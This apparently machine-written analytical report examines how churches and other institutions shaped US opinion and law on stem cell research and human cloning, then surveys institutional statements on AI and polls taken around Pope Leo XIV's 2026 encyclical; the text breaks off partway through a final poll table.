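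Party became important among the public as a whole only during the decade. Republican leaders were divided in 2001, and until 2003 party had no significant effect on support once researchers allowed for religion and other traits. In 2004 the Democratic presidential candidate, John Kerry, campaigned for more funding. Pollsters interviewed the same 425 registered voters before and after a presidential debate that October, and the share who knew Kerry's position rose from 43% to 68%. After the election, the gap between Democrats and Republicans widened. Graduates were already strongly split by party in 2002, and people without a degree now began to divide in the same way, though less sharply. Cues from party leaders therefore help explain why conservative Republicans did not change their views, but not why most other groups became more favourable.

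Better knowledge is another possible cause. In Pew's 2005 poll, 68% of those who had heard a lot about the issue favoured the research, compared with a third of those who had heard nothing. But supporters may pay more attention to the issue. *Effects of value predispositions, mass media use, and knowledge on public attitudes* (Ho, Brossard and Scheufele, 2008) used a national panel interviewed three times between 2002 and 2005. It found that values shaped attitudes most, news coverage had less influence, and scientific knowledge had a minor role. Knowledge had a weaker effect on religious and conservative people. Scheufele told the University of Wisconsin–Madison that many religious people were already well informed about the research, so more facts would make little difference to them.

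Pew reported that 52% of opponents said religion had influenced them most, compared with 7% of supporters, who more often named the media or their education. People are poor judges of what formed their opinions, but a 2005 survey of 1,200 Americans also linked views on the research to religion and the media. According to *Understanding Public Support for Stem Cell Research* (2009), trust in university scientists, trust in religious leaders, churchgoing, familiarity with the issue and watching national television news together explained about 31% of the variation in how much benefit people expected from the research.

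Patient stories could explain why support rose among so many groups at once. Newspapers and television quoted many more supporters than opponents and emphasised the duty to help patients. In Nisbet and Markowitz's model, someone near the middle was about 18 percentage points more likely to favour the research in 2005 than in 2002, even after adjustment for religion, party, beliefs about science and how well informed people felt. Something that reached nearly everyone must have changed, and patient stories fit that description. But no researcher seems to have compared people who saw those stories with similar people who did not, so this explanation is an inference from timing.

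### Does moral language change minds?

In *Moral Concerns and Policy Attitudes*, Clifford, Jerit and colleagues (2015) tested whether the language of the debate affected opinion. They used Moral Foundations Theory, which holds that people judge right and wrong through quick intuitions about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Visitors to a research website completed a questionnaire on how much each of these mattered to them. Between September 2007 and the end of 2010, 13,332 visitors also answered a question about federal funding for research with newly created embryonic stem cells. The researchers counted the moral words for and against the research that appeared in the New York Times during the week each person answered.

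Both sides talked overwhelmingly about care and harm. Opponents spoke of harm to developing life and seldom of the sanctity of the embryo, although an earlier article, *The Competition for Worldviews* (Nisbet, 2005), called disgust at stem cell research the "Yuck Factor".

Clifford and colleagues compared people who cared a great deal about others' suffering (the 75th percentile) with people who cared less (the 25th). Among those very interested in politics, the people who cared more were 19 points more likely to support funding. The difference was 4 points among the somewhat interested. Among the uninterested, the people who cared more were 12 points less likely to support funding, but this difference could be due to chance. Interest in politics did not similarly strengthen the link between concern for sanctity and stem cell views. These results support the idea that politically interested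 people had learned from the debate to connect compassion with the research.

They then compared support from week to week among people very interested in politics. Support was an estimated 18 points lower in a week with five opposing moral words and no supporting ones than in a week with neither. With five words on each side it was 20 points higher, though the effect just missed statistical significance. Opposing words seemed to reduce support most among more compassionate people, by 28 points compared with 13 among the less compassionate, but the study was too small to be sure of that difference.

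These effects are too large to take literally, since reading a religious message moved opinion by only about 1 point in the pooled experiments, and many people in this study had probably not read the newspaper that week. The 13,332 answers came from only about 170 weeks, most of them with little or no moral language, so a few unusual weeks largely determine the estimates. Different people answered each week, and other news could have influenced them. The sample was 71% liberal, and 51% never attended church, so it is a poor guide to how practising Catholics responded to their bishops. The link between compassion and support is more reliable than the weekly effects. If it is right, the bishops chose to compete on compassion, the value that patients could appeal to most easily.

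### The bishops and John Kerry

As well as arguing about policy, some bishops in 2004 warned Catholics about a candidate, John Kerry, a Catholic who supported legal abortion. Archbishop Raymond Burke of St Louis said Kerry should not present himself for communion there, and Bishop Michael Sheridan of Colorado Springs said Catholics who voted for such candidates should confess before receiving it. As many as ten dioceses issued similar warnings, though most bishops did not. The Vatican had earlier issued a doctrinal note telling Catholic politicians not to support laws that contradicted Church teaching.

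*The Bishops and Their Flock* (Hofstetter, Ayers and Perry, 2008) analysed a poll of 493 Catholics taken for Time magazine that June. About 60% had heard of the bishops' warnings and 53% of the Vatican's note. The paper compared Catholics who had heard of these statements with those who had not, adjusting for party, ideology, religious commitment and other traits.

| Group of Catholics | Share of sample | Heard the bishops' warnings: change in chance of choosing Kerry | Heard the doctrinal note: change in chance of choosing Kerry |
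|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 20.5% | −45 points | −42 points |
| Moderate | 39.2% | No significant change | +31 |
| Liberal | 40.3% | +25 | +18 |
| All Catholics | 100% | +1 | +10 |

The overall figure for the warnings is the average of the three groups, weighted by size:

0.205 × (−45) + 0.392 × 0 + 0.403 × 25 = 0.9 points.

The evidence is too thin to support Hofstetter and colleagues' conclusion that the messages helped Kerry slightly. The estimate of −45 points depends on a comparison group of only about 25 conservative Catholics who had not heard the warnings. As with the surveys on *Laudato Si'*, people were not exposed to the news at random. Conservative Catholics who already disliked Kerry were more likely to follow stories about his quarrel with the bishops, as were liberals who admired him. The interviews also took place five months before the election. The study contains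 no evidence that the warnings lost Kerry many Catholic votes overall, and it cannot establish that they won him any.

The bishops were trying to influence how Catholics voted, and in the same poll 70% of Catholics also said the Church should not do this.

### Five popular votes

State votes tested the bishops' influence more directly, because voters decided on the research itself. The last of the five votes came long after Obama lifted the federal limits.

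| Vote | What a yes vote would do | Result | Democratic candidate's share in the state that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2004 | Borrow $3 billion for research | 59% yes | 54% (Kerry) |
| Missouri, 2006 | Protect research that federal law allows | 51% yes | 50% (Claire McCaskill, Senate) |
| New Jersey, 2007 | Borrow $450 million for research | 47% yes | No statewide candidate |
| Michigan, 2008 | Allow scientists to make cell lines from spare IVF embryos | 53% yes | 57% (Obama) |
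| California, 2020 | Borrow a further $5.5 billion | 51% yes | 63% (Joe Biden) |

In California in 2004 the church deliberately kept its moral argument out of the main campaign. Bishops called the research "playing God" and priests taught this to their parishioners, but the opposition's case in the official voter guide was almost entirely about cost. Carol Hogan of the California Catholic Conference explained in the Los Angeles Times article *Morality Goes Mum in Stem-Cell Fight* that supporters would win if the vote divided the state over abortion. Supporters had raised about $15 million, according to Holtz in *Notebook*, and in September their opponents were $12 million behind. Television advertisements showed Fox, the paralysed actor Christopher Reeve and sick children. Arnold Schwarzenegger, the Republican governor, backed the measure.

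Dragojlovic (2014), in *Voting for stem cells*, combined three pre-election polls in California with county data. Moral opposition to the measure was weaker in counties where chronic disease was more common and in those with more elderly residents. Dragojlovic argues that people who see more illness give more weight to possible cures. This fits the idea that patients' stories mattered, but the counties may have differed in other ways, and the residents who saw more illness were not necessarily those with weaker objections.

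The Catholic bishops' narrowest defeat in a vote on the ethics of stem cell research came in Missouri in 2006. The Catholic Church and the Missouri Baptist Convention campaigned against the state's stem cell research amendment, while the Republican governor, Matt Blunt, supported it. Reynolds (2006) reported in *Millions more in funds for Missouri for stem cell research amendment* that supporters had raised $28.7 million by mid-October and opponents $1.2 million. Nearly all the supporters' money came from James and Virginia Stowers, cancer survivors who had founded a medical research institute in the state. The amendment passed by fewer than 47,000 votes out of nearly 2.1 million, according to the Associated Press' *Stem cell opponents to continue seeking restrictions in Missouri* (2006).

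The Missouri amendment's ballot wording may have helped it, because it promised to ban human cloning and so gave voters who disliked cloning a reason to vote yes. Opponents objected that the amendment banned only attempts to produce a cloned baby and would let scientists clone embryos for research. According to exit polls, religious belief and views on abortion were the main factors in how people voted.

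New Jersey was the only state where voters said no, and it was the first time since 1990 that they had rejected a statewide ballot question. Christianity Today's *No Sale on Stem Cells* reported that New Jersey Right to Life warned of both cloned embryos and higher property taxes to repay the bonds. It is impossible to tell from the result alone how much each argument mattered. The state had already committed $270 million to stem cell research, and some voters may have thought that was enough.

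In Michigan the church could finally afford a campaign of similar size. The Michigan Catholic Conference and Right to Life of Michigan founded the main group opposing the 2008 stem cell proposal, which the group argued "goes too far". The conference sent material to 500,000 households and had given $2.79 million by late October, according to the Detroit News' *Support Slips for Stem Cell Proposal* (2008). The State of Michigan's *2008 Ballot Question Expenditure Report* lists final totals of $9.2 million for the proposal and $6.5 million against it.

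In a month of heavy advertising, the measure's lead in the Detroit News poll fell 15 points, from 50–32 to 46–43. Each poll had about 400 respondents, judging by the reported 5-point margin of error, so the fall has a standard error of about 6.5 points. The campaign may therefore have reduced the lead by as little as 2 points or as much as 28. As with GM labels in California, some of the drop would probably have happened even with a smaller church contribution.

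Money does not explain the five results in any simple way. Missouri's opponents had less than a twentieth of their rivals' money and won 49% of the vote, while Michigan's opponents had about two-thirds as much as their rivals and won 47%. California's supporters spent about $20 million in 2020 against almost no organised opposition, but won a smaller share of the vote than in 2004. Donors may also give most where they expect a close vote, which would hide the effect of their spending.

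Party does not explain the differences between states any better. Stem cell measures ran about 5 points ahead of Kerry in California in 2004, but 4 points behind Obama in Michigan in 2008 and 12 behind Biden in California in 2020. By 2020 the federal government funded the research, and the main argument was whether California should borrow more for it. The evidence that ballot wording mattered is also indirect, because it comes from large differences between polls and from the Missouri cloning clause. Five votes are too few to separate the effects of wording, money and party from everything else that differed.

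Practising Catholics were too few to defeat any of these measures alone, but in Missouri they could have made the difference. Suppose that a fifth of the state's voters were Catholic and that 45% of those attended Mass weekly or nearly so. They would make up 9% of the electorate. The measure won by 2.2 points, so it would have failed if 1.1% of all voters had switched from yes to no:

1.1 ÷ 9 = 0.12, or 12 in every 100 practising Catholics.

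That is a large change to expect from a campaign among people who had heard their bishops' views for years. The bishops' other option was to persuade Catholics who seldom went to Mass, but most of them supported the research.

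## Human cloning: wide agreement and no federal ban

Missouri's stem cell amendment included a promise to ban human cloning, which few voters anywhere would have opposed. Congress considered a federal ban in 1998 and again between 2001 and 2003. By then both parties accepted that cloning a child should be illegal, yet no ban became law.

### The reaction to Dolly

Soon after Scottish scientists announced in February 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, President Bill Clinton barred federal money for human cloning, which left private laboratories free to try it. He also asked the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, a panel of outside experts, for advice.

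The commission heard from theologians, including Albert Moraczewski, a Catholic priest who testified that cloning went beyond the authority God had given people, according to *The societal opportunities and challenges of genome editing*. But the commission's own chapter, *Religious Perspectives*, describes religious positions on cloning as differing in their premises, arguments and conclusions. In June the commission recommended a federal law against cloning a child, mainly because of the danger to the child. The law would lapse after a few years unless Congress renewed it.

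Other institutions condemned cloning for their own reasons. WorldWide Religious News' *Only religious group that says this type of reproduction* reports that Conservative Jewish authorities objected because Dolly took many failed attempts, and similar failures in humans would mean creating and killing babies with major birth defects. The United Methodist Church worried about the exploitation of women and about companies directing research for profit. The Catholic Church objected to cloning, as it did to IVF, because it separates conception from sex between husband and wife. A federation of American biology societies adopted a voluntary five-year moratorium. Institutions could condemn cloning a baby without settling their differences over why it was wrong. Those differences still mattered for other questions, since someone who objects only to the risk could accept cloning once it was safe,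 while someone who objects to destroying embryos must also oppose cloning for research.

### Did the churches create the opposition?

A Time/CNN poll taken within days of the Dolly news, before most churches had said anything, found that about nine in ten Americans opposed cloning humans. Opinion has hardly changed since. In Gallup's polls, 7% of Americans called human cloning morally acceptable and 88% called it wrong in May 2001, compared with 9% and 86% in May 2026. Acceptance peaked at 16% in 2018. Churchgoing declined over those 25 years, so opposition should have weakened if it had depended on sermons.

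People without a religion were also mostly opposed. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Detailed Survey Results* includes an ABC News and Beliefnet poll of 1,024 adults from August 2001, with separate questions on cloning humans and cloning embryos for medical treatments.

| Group | Cloning humans should be illegal | Cloning for medical treatments should be illegal |
|---|---|---|
| Evangelical Protestants | 95% | 79% |
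| Catholics | 91% | 65% |
| Other Protestants | 83% | 53% |
| No religion | 77% | 46% |
| All adults | 87% | 63% |

If everyone had held the views of people without a religion, opposition to cloning humans would have been 10 points lower but still overwhelming. Opposition to cloning for treatments would have been 17 points lower, making it a minority view instead of a majority one. These differences are only a rough guide to the churches' influence. People without a religion differ from others in age, sex and education, which may widen the gap, but they also live in a culture shaped by Christianity, which may narrow it.

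John Evans's *Religion and human cloning* (2002), the first academic analysis of such polls, used a Pew survey. According to Hagelin's *Religion and opinion about reproductive human cloning* (2004), Evans linked religious belief to opposition and education to support. Hagelin found no link between religion and opinion among 3,503 students in Indonesia, Kenya, Sweden and the United States. Among both the religiously active and the inactive, 74% took a negative view. But the Swedes were the least religious of the four groups and more negative than the Americans and Kenyans, so differences between countries may have hidden an effect of religion.

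In an online survey of 3,909 volunteers reported in *Religious Opposition to Cloning* (Bainbridge, 2003), 46% of those who never attended religious services wanted a law against cloning human beings, compared with 79% of those who attended several times a week. Opponents also tended to be wary of nuclear power and space exploration, so part of their objection was probably to new technology in general.

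All these studies compared different people at one time, so they cannot show that a church changed anybody's mind. Opposition to cloning babies appeared early, stayed stable and was strong among secular people, which suggests that the churches mostly expressed a view the public already held. They may have had more influence on cloning for research, where opinion was less settled. In November 2001, 54% of Americans told Gallup they approved of cloning "designed to aid medical research that might find treatments". Six months later, 34% favoured cloning human embryos for use in medical research.

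### Two bills for one ban

Two rival bills reached the Senate in February 1998. One, from the Democrats Dianne Feinstein and Edward Kennedy, would have banned only cloning to produce a child, and the biotechnology industry and medical researchers supported it. The other, from three Republicans, would also have banned making cloned embryos for research, and anti-abortion groups and religious conservatives supported it. The Republican bill needed 60 votes to end debate and got 42, all from senators who opposed abortion. The industry had lobbied hard against it. After it failed, the industry made no effort to pass the Democratic bill it officially supported, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Failure to Pass Federal Cloning legislation, 1997-2003*.

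Congress returned to the subject after two teams announced, in December 2000 and January 2001, that they would try to clone a person. In the House, David Weldon, a Florida Republican, proposed a permanent ban on all human cloning, with up to 10 years in prison and civil penalties starting at $1 million. The American Society for Cell Biology objected in *House Votes to Criminalize Cloning* that the bill would also keep out treatments developed abroad from cloned cells. James Greenwood, a Pennsylvania Republican, offered a substitute that banned only cloning to produce a child, and only for 10 years. It failed, according to Voteview's *107th Congress > House > Vote 300* (2001), and a similar substitute failed in 2003.

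| Vote | What members voted on | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, February 1998 | Ending debate on a ban on all cloning | 42 | 54 |
| House, July 2001 | Banning only cloning to produce a child | 178 | 249 |
| House, July 2001 | Banning all cloning | 265 | 162 |
| House, February 2003 | Banning only cloning to produce a child | 174 | 231 |
| House, February 2003 | Banning all cloning | 241 | 155 |

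President George W. Bush supported the Weldon bill, so only the Senate stood in its way. There Sam Brownback, a Kansas Republican, and Mary Landrieu, a Louisiana Democrat, sponsored a matching bill, while Feinstein and Kennedy again proposed a narrower one. California Healthline's *Proposed Cloning Bans ‘Appear Dead’ in Senate, Passage Not Likely Anytime Soon* reported that senators were about evenly divided, with roughly 12 undecided. That left each side with about

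(100 − 12) ÷ 2 = 44 votes.

Even if all the undecided senators had joined one side, that side would have had only 56 of the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster. In June 2002 both camps offered compromises. Brownback and Landrieu considered a temporary moratorium, and supporters of research cloning considered stricter controls on laboratories. The compromises were not enough, and the Senate put off the vote. It did not vote on the equivalent 2003 bills either.

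### Allies who supported abortion rights

In 1998 only the biotechnology industry, researchers, anti-abortion groups and religious conservatives lobbied visibly. In 2001 and 2002 some environmentalists and women's health advocates also spoke against research cloning. Judy Norsigian, of the collective that wrote the women's health book *Our Bodies, Ourselves*, and Brent Blackwelder, president of Friends of the Earth, testified to Congress. They feared that laboratories would need eggs from large numbers of women, who would take risky hormones to produce them, and that cloning would lead to genetically designed children.

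Members of this alliance had different reasons for opposing cloning. Anti-abortion groups wanted the law to protect the embryo as a human life. Most advocates of abortion rights hesitated even to question research cloning because they feared raising the embryo's moral status. Several of those who did join the campaign wanted a moratorium instead of a permanent ban, or accepted stem cell research on spare IVF embryos, which the bishops condemned.

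The alliance brought few votes. Twelve liberal Democrats, eight of them with perfect voting records on abortion rights, backed the Weldon bill in 2001, but it passed by 103 votes, so their votes did not decide the result. Landrieu, who also supported abortion rights, was a more valuable ally because the Senate was so closely divided. But Orrin Hatch, a Utah Republican who opposed abortion, backed the narrower bill. Some religious thinkers were moving the same way. Sondra Wheeler, a professor of Christian ethics, said in Beliefnet's *Reports of cloned baby overshadow subtle shift* (2003) that a growing number of ethicists who had once accepted research only on leftover embryos now supported cloning embryos.

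### From a moral claim to a definition

A bishop, a feminist and a cell biologist can all agree that nobody should clone a person, but a criminal law has to specify the forbidden act. A law against putting a nucleus into an egg also bans research cloning. A law against placing a cloned embryo in a womb lets scientists make cloned embryos but in effect requires their destruction. To someone who thinks an embryo is a human being, the second law may be worse than none. First Things' *Arizona Public Policy Communicates Message that Human Cloning is Immoral* called laws of the second kind "phony bans".

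The public was also divided over research on cloned embryos. In late 2001 the pollster Ipsos-Reid asked 1,000 Americans to choose among three policies. Of these, 33% wanted a complete ban, 39% wanted to ban cloning people but allow research on cloned embryos, and 21% opposed any law restricting the research. So 72% wanted a law against cloning people, but neither version had a majority.

The split let lawmakers oppose either bill without defending the cloning of babies. A senator who disliked the Republican bill, for example, could support the Democratic one and truthfully tell voters that he wanted a ban. In the House, supporters of a total ban helped defeat the narrower bill twice, although it would have outlawed cloning babies, which nearly everyone condemned. Each side preferred no law to the other side's law, and each had enough votes under the Senate's rules to block the other's bill.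 Drafters of any broad prohibition, including a ban on superintelligent AI, also have to define its scope.

The wording of polls also mattered. Gallup's *America* (2002) found that 53% of Americans favoured a law prohibiting the cloning of human beings when they could answer only "favor" or "oppose", and 39% when the question also offered "unsure". Opinion was much firmer when Gallup asked about cloning that leads to a birth. In January 2003, 86% said it should be illegal. Soon after the House passed its first ban, the biotechnology industry's lobbyists were planning to "push back" in the Senate, as Kim Coghill reported for BioWorld. They did not need to change public opinion about cloning that leads to a birth.

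### What predicted state laws

Several states acted while Congress was deadlocked. The New Atlantis' *Appendix* lists seven states that prohibit all human cloning, including Arizona, Michigan and Virginia, and ten that prohibit it only when it is used to produce children, including California, Massachusetts and Missouri.

Stabile (2007), in *Demographic profile of states with human cloning laws*, examined why some states with cloning laws chose permissive ones and others chose restrictive ones. States with greater biotechnological capacity, more permissive abortion laws, more liberal politics and smaller shares of evangelical Protestants were more likely to allow research cloning. States with larger shares of Catholics were also more likely to have permissive laws, although Stabile had expected the opposite.

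The Catholic result does not mean that bishops favoured research cloning or that lay Catholics campaigned for it. Connecticut, Massachusetts, New Jersey and Rhode Island are heavily Catholic and allow research cloning, but they are also liberal, and most have strong biotechnology industries or universities. With fewer than 20 states to compare, nobody can separate these influences reliably. Still, having many Catholic residents was evidently not enough to turn the bishops' position into law. The study also left out states without a cloning law, so it cannot explain why some states acted and others did not.

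Stabile (2006), in *National Determinants of Cloning Policy*, found that richer countries and those with permissive abortion laws were more likely to support research cloning. Governments seem to have based the scope of their cloning laws largely on what they had already decided about embryos and fetuses.

### The United Nations and national laws

The same dispute arose at the United Nations. In 2001 the General Assembly began work on a treaty against cloning people, a practice every government said it opposed. Some governments, including the United States and Costa Rica, wanted the treaty to cover all human cloning, while others, including Britain, wanted to keep cloning for research legal. In late 2004 negotiators gave up on a treaty and turned to a declaration.

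The Assembly adopted the declaration on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions and 36 countries absent, so fewer than half of the members voted for it. It asks states to ban all types of cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life. A government can read that as a ban on all cloning or only on cloning to produce babies. South Africa's delegate called the ambiguity deliberate, according to the United Nations (2005). The declaration is not binding, and Britain, India and South Korea said at once that it would not change their policies. Norway had banned both kinds of cloning but voted against the declaration because it lacked consensus.

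Individual countries did better. *Variations and voids* (Pattinson and Caulfield, 2004) examined 30 countries and found that 23 had national legislation. None permitted cloning to produce a child. Research cloning was not permitted in 17 and possibly legal in the other 13, though only Britain and Belgium had deliberately legislated to allow it.

In November 2001 an anti-abortion group won a court ruling that Britain's 1990 embryo law did not cover cloned embryos. Within weeks, Parliament made it a crime to place one in a womb. A higher court later restored the regulator's power over cloned embryos. Because Parliament had already allowed embryo research under licence, it could ban cloned babies without first settling the status of the embryo.

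Other countries avoided a final decision on scope. Israel imposed a five-year moratorium on cloning people that did not mention research cloning. The Netherlands prohibited making embryos for research, but the same law included a way to lift the ban later. Similar proposals in Washington, Greenwood's 10-year limit and the Senate moratorium, both failed.

### Did anyone need a law?

Congress may have had no reason to hurry. Kennedy told the Senate in 1998 that no reputable scientist wanted to clone human beings and that it could not yet be done. The Food and Drug Administration also claimed authority over human cloning, though it could consider only safety and effectiveness. In December 2002 a sect announced the birth of a cloned baby but never produced evidence, and no one is known to have cloned a child since.

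Lack of urgency explains the 1998 failure better than the later ones. By 2001 few members of Congress still argued that cloning was a distant prospect, and the House passed a ban twice. Other countries legislated even though no cloned child was expected soon. If lack of urgency had been the only obstacle, the Senate could have quickly passed the part everyone agreed on.

The deadlock was probably easy to tolerate because the issue wasn't urgent. Neither camp had to explain to an injured family why it had blocked the other's bill, so neither had much reason to compromise. Alabama's legislators, by contrast, acted within three weeks of the embryo ruling because patients were already losing access to treatment.

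## What institutions have said about AI and what polls have shown since

Congress could not pass a law on human cloning even though nearly everyone in the debate condemned the same act, the birth of a cloned child. Institutions' statements on AI address a wider range of harms. Most concern jobs, children, war or human dignity, and far fewer concern loss of control, the possibility that AI systems will act against people's wishes and nobody will be able to stop or correct them. A church that wants rules on chatbots for children does not necessarily support limits on the most powerful models.

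### The pope's encyclical

Pope Leo XIV signed his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), on 15 May 2026, and the Vatican released it on 25 May. The Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) notes that the signing fell on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII defended the rights of industrial workers. The encyclical is about human dignity and the effects of rapid technological change on work, social relations and the common good, according to the US Conference of Catholic Bishops' web page *Magnifica Humanitas*.

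Leo asked governments to regulate AI. He wrote that abstract appeals to ethics were not enough and called for "robust legal frameworks, independent oversight, informed users" and politicians who accept their responsibility, as quoted in the National Catholic Register's *Pope Leo XIV’s Call for AI Guardrails Is Resonating on Capitol Hill*. Many different bills could satisfy that request. Leo also wrote of "disarming" AI, which Anthony Granado, who meets politicians on behalf of the American bishops, explained as slowing it down. Of Leo's requests, this one comes closest to what people worried about loss of control want, although people could also want to slow AI down to protect workers.

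In January 2025 two Vatican offices published *Antiqua et Nova*, a long note on AI. Its passage on weapons mentions researchers who see AI as an "existential risk" because it might threaten the survival of whole regions or of humanity, and calls for serious attention to the danger. The concern grew out of the Church's older teaching on war. In June 2024 Pope Francis had told G7 leaders that no machine should ever choose to take a human life, and had asked them to ban lethal autonomous weapons.

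American Catholic officials have concentrated on more immediate problems. Granado told the National Catholic Register that online platforms were harming children and that companies might replace workers without supporting them. Jason Adkins, who directs the Minnesota Catholic Conference, worried about chatbots that encourage young people to harm themselves and insurers that use AI to refuse claims. Joseph Meaney of the National Catholic Bioethics Center called autonomous weapons "completely, ethically unacceptable". He objects to commanders choosing to let a machine select its targets. None of the three mentioned the possibility of AI systems escaping human control.

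### Evangelical statements

In April 2019 the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention published a statement of principles on AI, signed by dozens of evangelical leaders. The signatories expected AI to far surpass many human abilities but denied that it could ever have the worth of a person. They accepted military uses of AI within the limits of just war, as long as people kept moral responsibility, a more permissive position on weapons than the Vatican's.

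The Convention itself passed a resolution on AI in June 2023. Delegates asked leaders in government and industry to develop, regulate and use the technology with great care and to put human dignity at the centre of any rules. Like its 2024 resolution on IVF, the AI resolution could not bind local churches, and it did not back a particular bill.

In May 2025, two evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, went further in a letter to President Donald Trump. They wanted the United States to lead in AI, but they warned against autonomous machines that are smarter than people and that nobody knows how to control. Trump had reason to listen to these religious conservatives, but no denomination had voted on their statement.

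### Unions and professional bodies

In October 2025 the AFL-CIO union federation published a set of demands on AI: stronger bargaining rights, limits on harmful uses of AI at work, copyright protection, retraining, and a say for workers in how companies develop the technology. These demands are about power in the workplace, so a member could support all of them whether they feared that AI might escape human control or thought the idea absurd.

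Professional bodies have mostly written rules for their own work. The American Medical Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence", to stress that the technology should assist doctors, and in November 2023 it adopted principles on oversight, transparency, legal liability and insurers' use of automated decisions. In February 2023 the American Bar Association asked developers to keep AI under human authority, oversight and control, so that injured people would have someone to hold responsible. In July 2024 it told lawyers how their existing duties of competence and confidentiality apply when they use AI. In October 2022 the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, published principles for algorithmic systems that cover harm, privacy, explanation and the right to contest a decision.

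| Institution | Main concerns | Position on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Vatican, 2024–2026 | Dignity, work, war | Treated as a serious danger in 2025, in a passage on weapons |
| US Catholic officials, 2026 | Children, jobs, autonomous weapons | Not raised in their comments on the encyclical |
| Southern Baptist Convention, 2023 | Dignity | No specific demand |
| Moore and Rodriguez, 2025 | American leadership, uncontrolled machines | Explicit warning |
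| AFL-CIO, 2025 | Jobs, bargaining, copyright | No specific demand |
| American Medical Association, 2023 | Patients, liability | No specific demand |
| American Bar Association, 2023 | Accountability | Human control as a condition of legal responsibility |

These institutions would form a broad alliance if all their demands counted as support for "AI regulation," but the demands overlap much less on what a law should contain.

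### What the Annenberg panel recorded

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania happened to survey Americans about AI before and after the encyclical. The first interviews ran from 17 February to 20 March 2026 and the second from 16 June to 19 July. Of the 1,330 people in the first survey, 1,241 also answered the second. The center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) therefore gives two estimates of each change, one comparing the full samples and one following the people who answered twice.

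| Opinion | Feb–Mar | Jun–Jul | Change between full samples (95% interval) | Change among people interviewed twice (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not enough government regulation of AI so far | 65.4% | 67.9% | +2.5 (−2.1 to +7.2) | +3.4 (−0.3 to +7.1) |
| AI's impact on the country will be negative | 41.9% | 39.5% | −2.4 (−7.2 to +2.4) | −1.4 (−5.1 to +2.3) |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 48.9% | 60.6% | +11.8 (+6.9 to +16.6) | +12.5 (+9.0 to +16.1) |
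| Support new data centres in their area | 21.3% | 14.4% | −6.9 (−10.8 to −3.1) | −7.1 (−10.1 to −4.0) |

Only views on data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, clearly changed. Demand for regulation may have risen a little. The estimate from repeat interviews is close to statistical significance, but the pollsters called demand unchanged in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). Expectations of AI's effect on the country became slightly less negative, if they changed at all.

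Some apparent movement between the two published reports comes only from definitions. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), the release on the first survey, gives the share of independents who wanted more regulation as 72%. The release on the second survey gives 61% for both surveys, evidently because it sorts people into parties differently than the first release does.

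### Why these interviews cannot isolate the encyclical

The first round of interviews ended 66 days before the Vatican released *Magnifica Humanitas*, and the second began 22 days after. Other events in those three months could also have changed people's answers. The published results are not broken down by religion, and the questionnaire did not ask whether people had heard of the encyclical. Researchers therefore cannot estimate its effect by comparing how opinion changed among people who were exposed to it and people who were not.

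Opposition to data centres also had other sources. Protesters were rallying against them in dozens of states, and New York and Texas paused permits for large ones. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026), a survey of 2,702 registered voters in early April, found that opposition had already grown substantially over the previous year. Between the two Annenberg surveys, opposition rose by 12 points among Democrats, from 57% to 69%, and by 15 among Republicans, from 39% to 54%. Republican Catholics were becoming less favourable towards Leo in the same period, so he is unlikely to have caused the larger rise among Republicans.

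Could the panel have detected an effect of the encyclical on demand for regulation? The interval for people interviewed twice is 7.4 points wide, which implies a standard error of 7.4 ÷ 3.92, or 1.9 points. By the usual rule for 80% power, the panel could reliably detect only a national change of at least

2.8 × 1.9 = 5.3 points.

If Catholics are a fifth of adults and only their opinion changed, it would have had to move by about 26 points (5.3 ÷ 0.20). Nothing in the research on religious messages suggests a shift of that size. A breakdown by religion would have helped only a little, because the panel probably included about 250 Catholics, too few to detect a change smaller than about 12 points.

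Opinion also had limited room to move. Before anyone had read the encyclical, two-thirds of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, already thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. Leo's call for regulation could persuade only the remaining third, most of whom thought the current level was about right.

The poll questions covered some of the institutions' concerns better than others. Across the two surveys, pollsters asked about AI's likely effect on 13 areas of life. Majorities expected harm to privacy (69%), children's safety online (61%) and jobs (58%), and only medical research had more optimists than pessimists. The list did not include war or loss of control, so the surveys would not have shown even a large effect of the encyclical on fear of uncontrollable AI, unless it also made people want more regulation.

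### Other polls taken around the release

A second poll series also looks stable. Pew Research Center (2026) found in late June that 52% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 50% a year earlier. The 2026 survey had a margin of error of 1.8 points. If the earlier survey was equally precise, the margin of error on the change is about 2.5 points, so the 2-point rise could be chance.

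The polls closest to the encyclical's release show how misleading a quick before-and-after comparison can be. In mid-May, two weeks before the release, 71% of Americans told YouGov that AI was advancing too fast. Between 29 May and 1 June, days after the release, 65% said so in answer to a similar question, according to YouGov's *Trump's base keeps shrinking, plus polls on AI, Ebola, and more* (2026). The drop is much more likely to come from the difference in the questions and ordinary sampling error than from the encyclical making people calmer about AI. A 6-point rise would have been equally weak evidence of the encyclical's influence, though a newspaper might well have called it a "Leo effect".

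The same YouGov poll found 60% opposed to data centres in their own community, almost the same as Annenberg's 61% a few weeks later. But adults under 30 were the least opposed age group in YouGov's sample (50%) and the most opposed in Annenberg's (70%). Since two national polls can differ this much, small changes from one pollster's survey to another's are weak evidence that opinion has shifted.

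### Agreement that came before the message

YouGov's poll also tested the encyclical's ideas. It showed people five lightly edited statements about AI, two of them from the encyclical, without saying who wrote them.

| Statement, in short | Source | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI does not know what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean | Pope Leo XIV | 83% |
| AI will open up new ways of doing things that people cannot yet imagine | Sundar Pichai, Google | 65% |
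| People can embrace AI to relieve suffering if they keep their capacity for relationship and love | Pope Leo XIV | 61% |
| AI will change jobs as earlier technologies did | Sam Altman, OpenAI | 54% |
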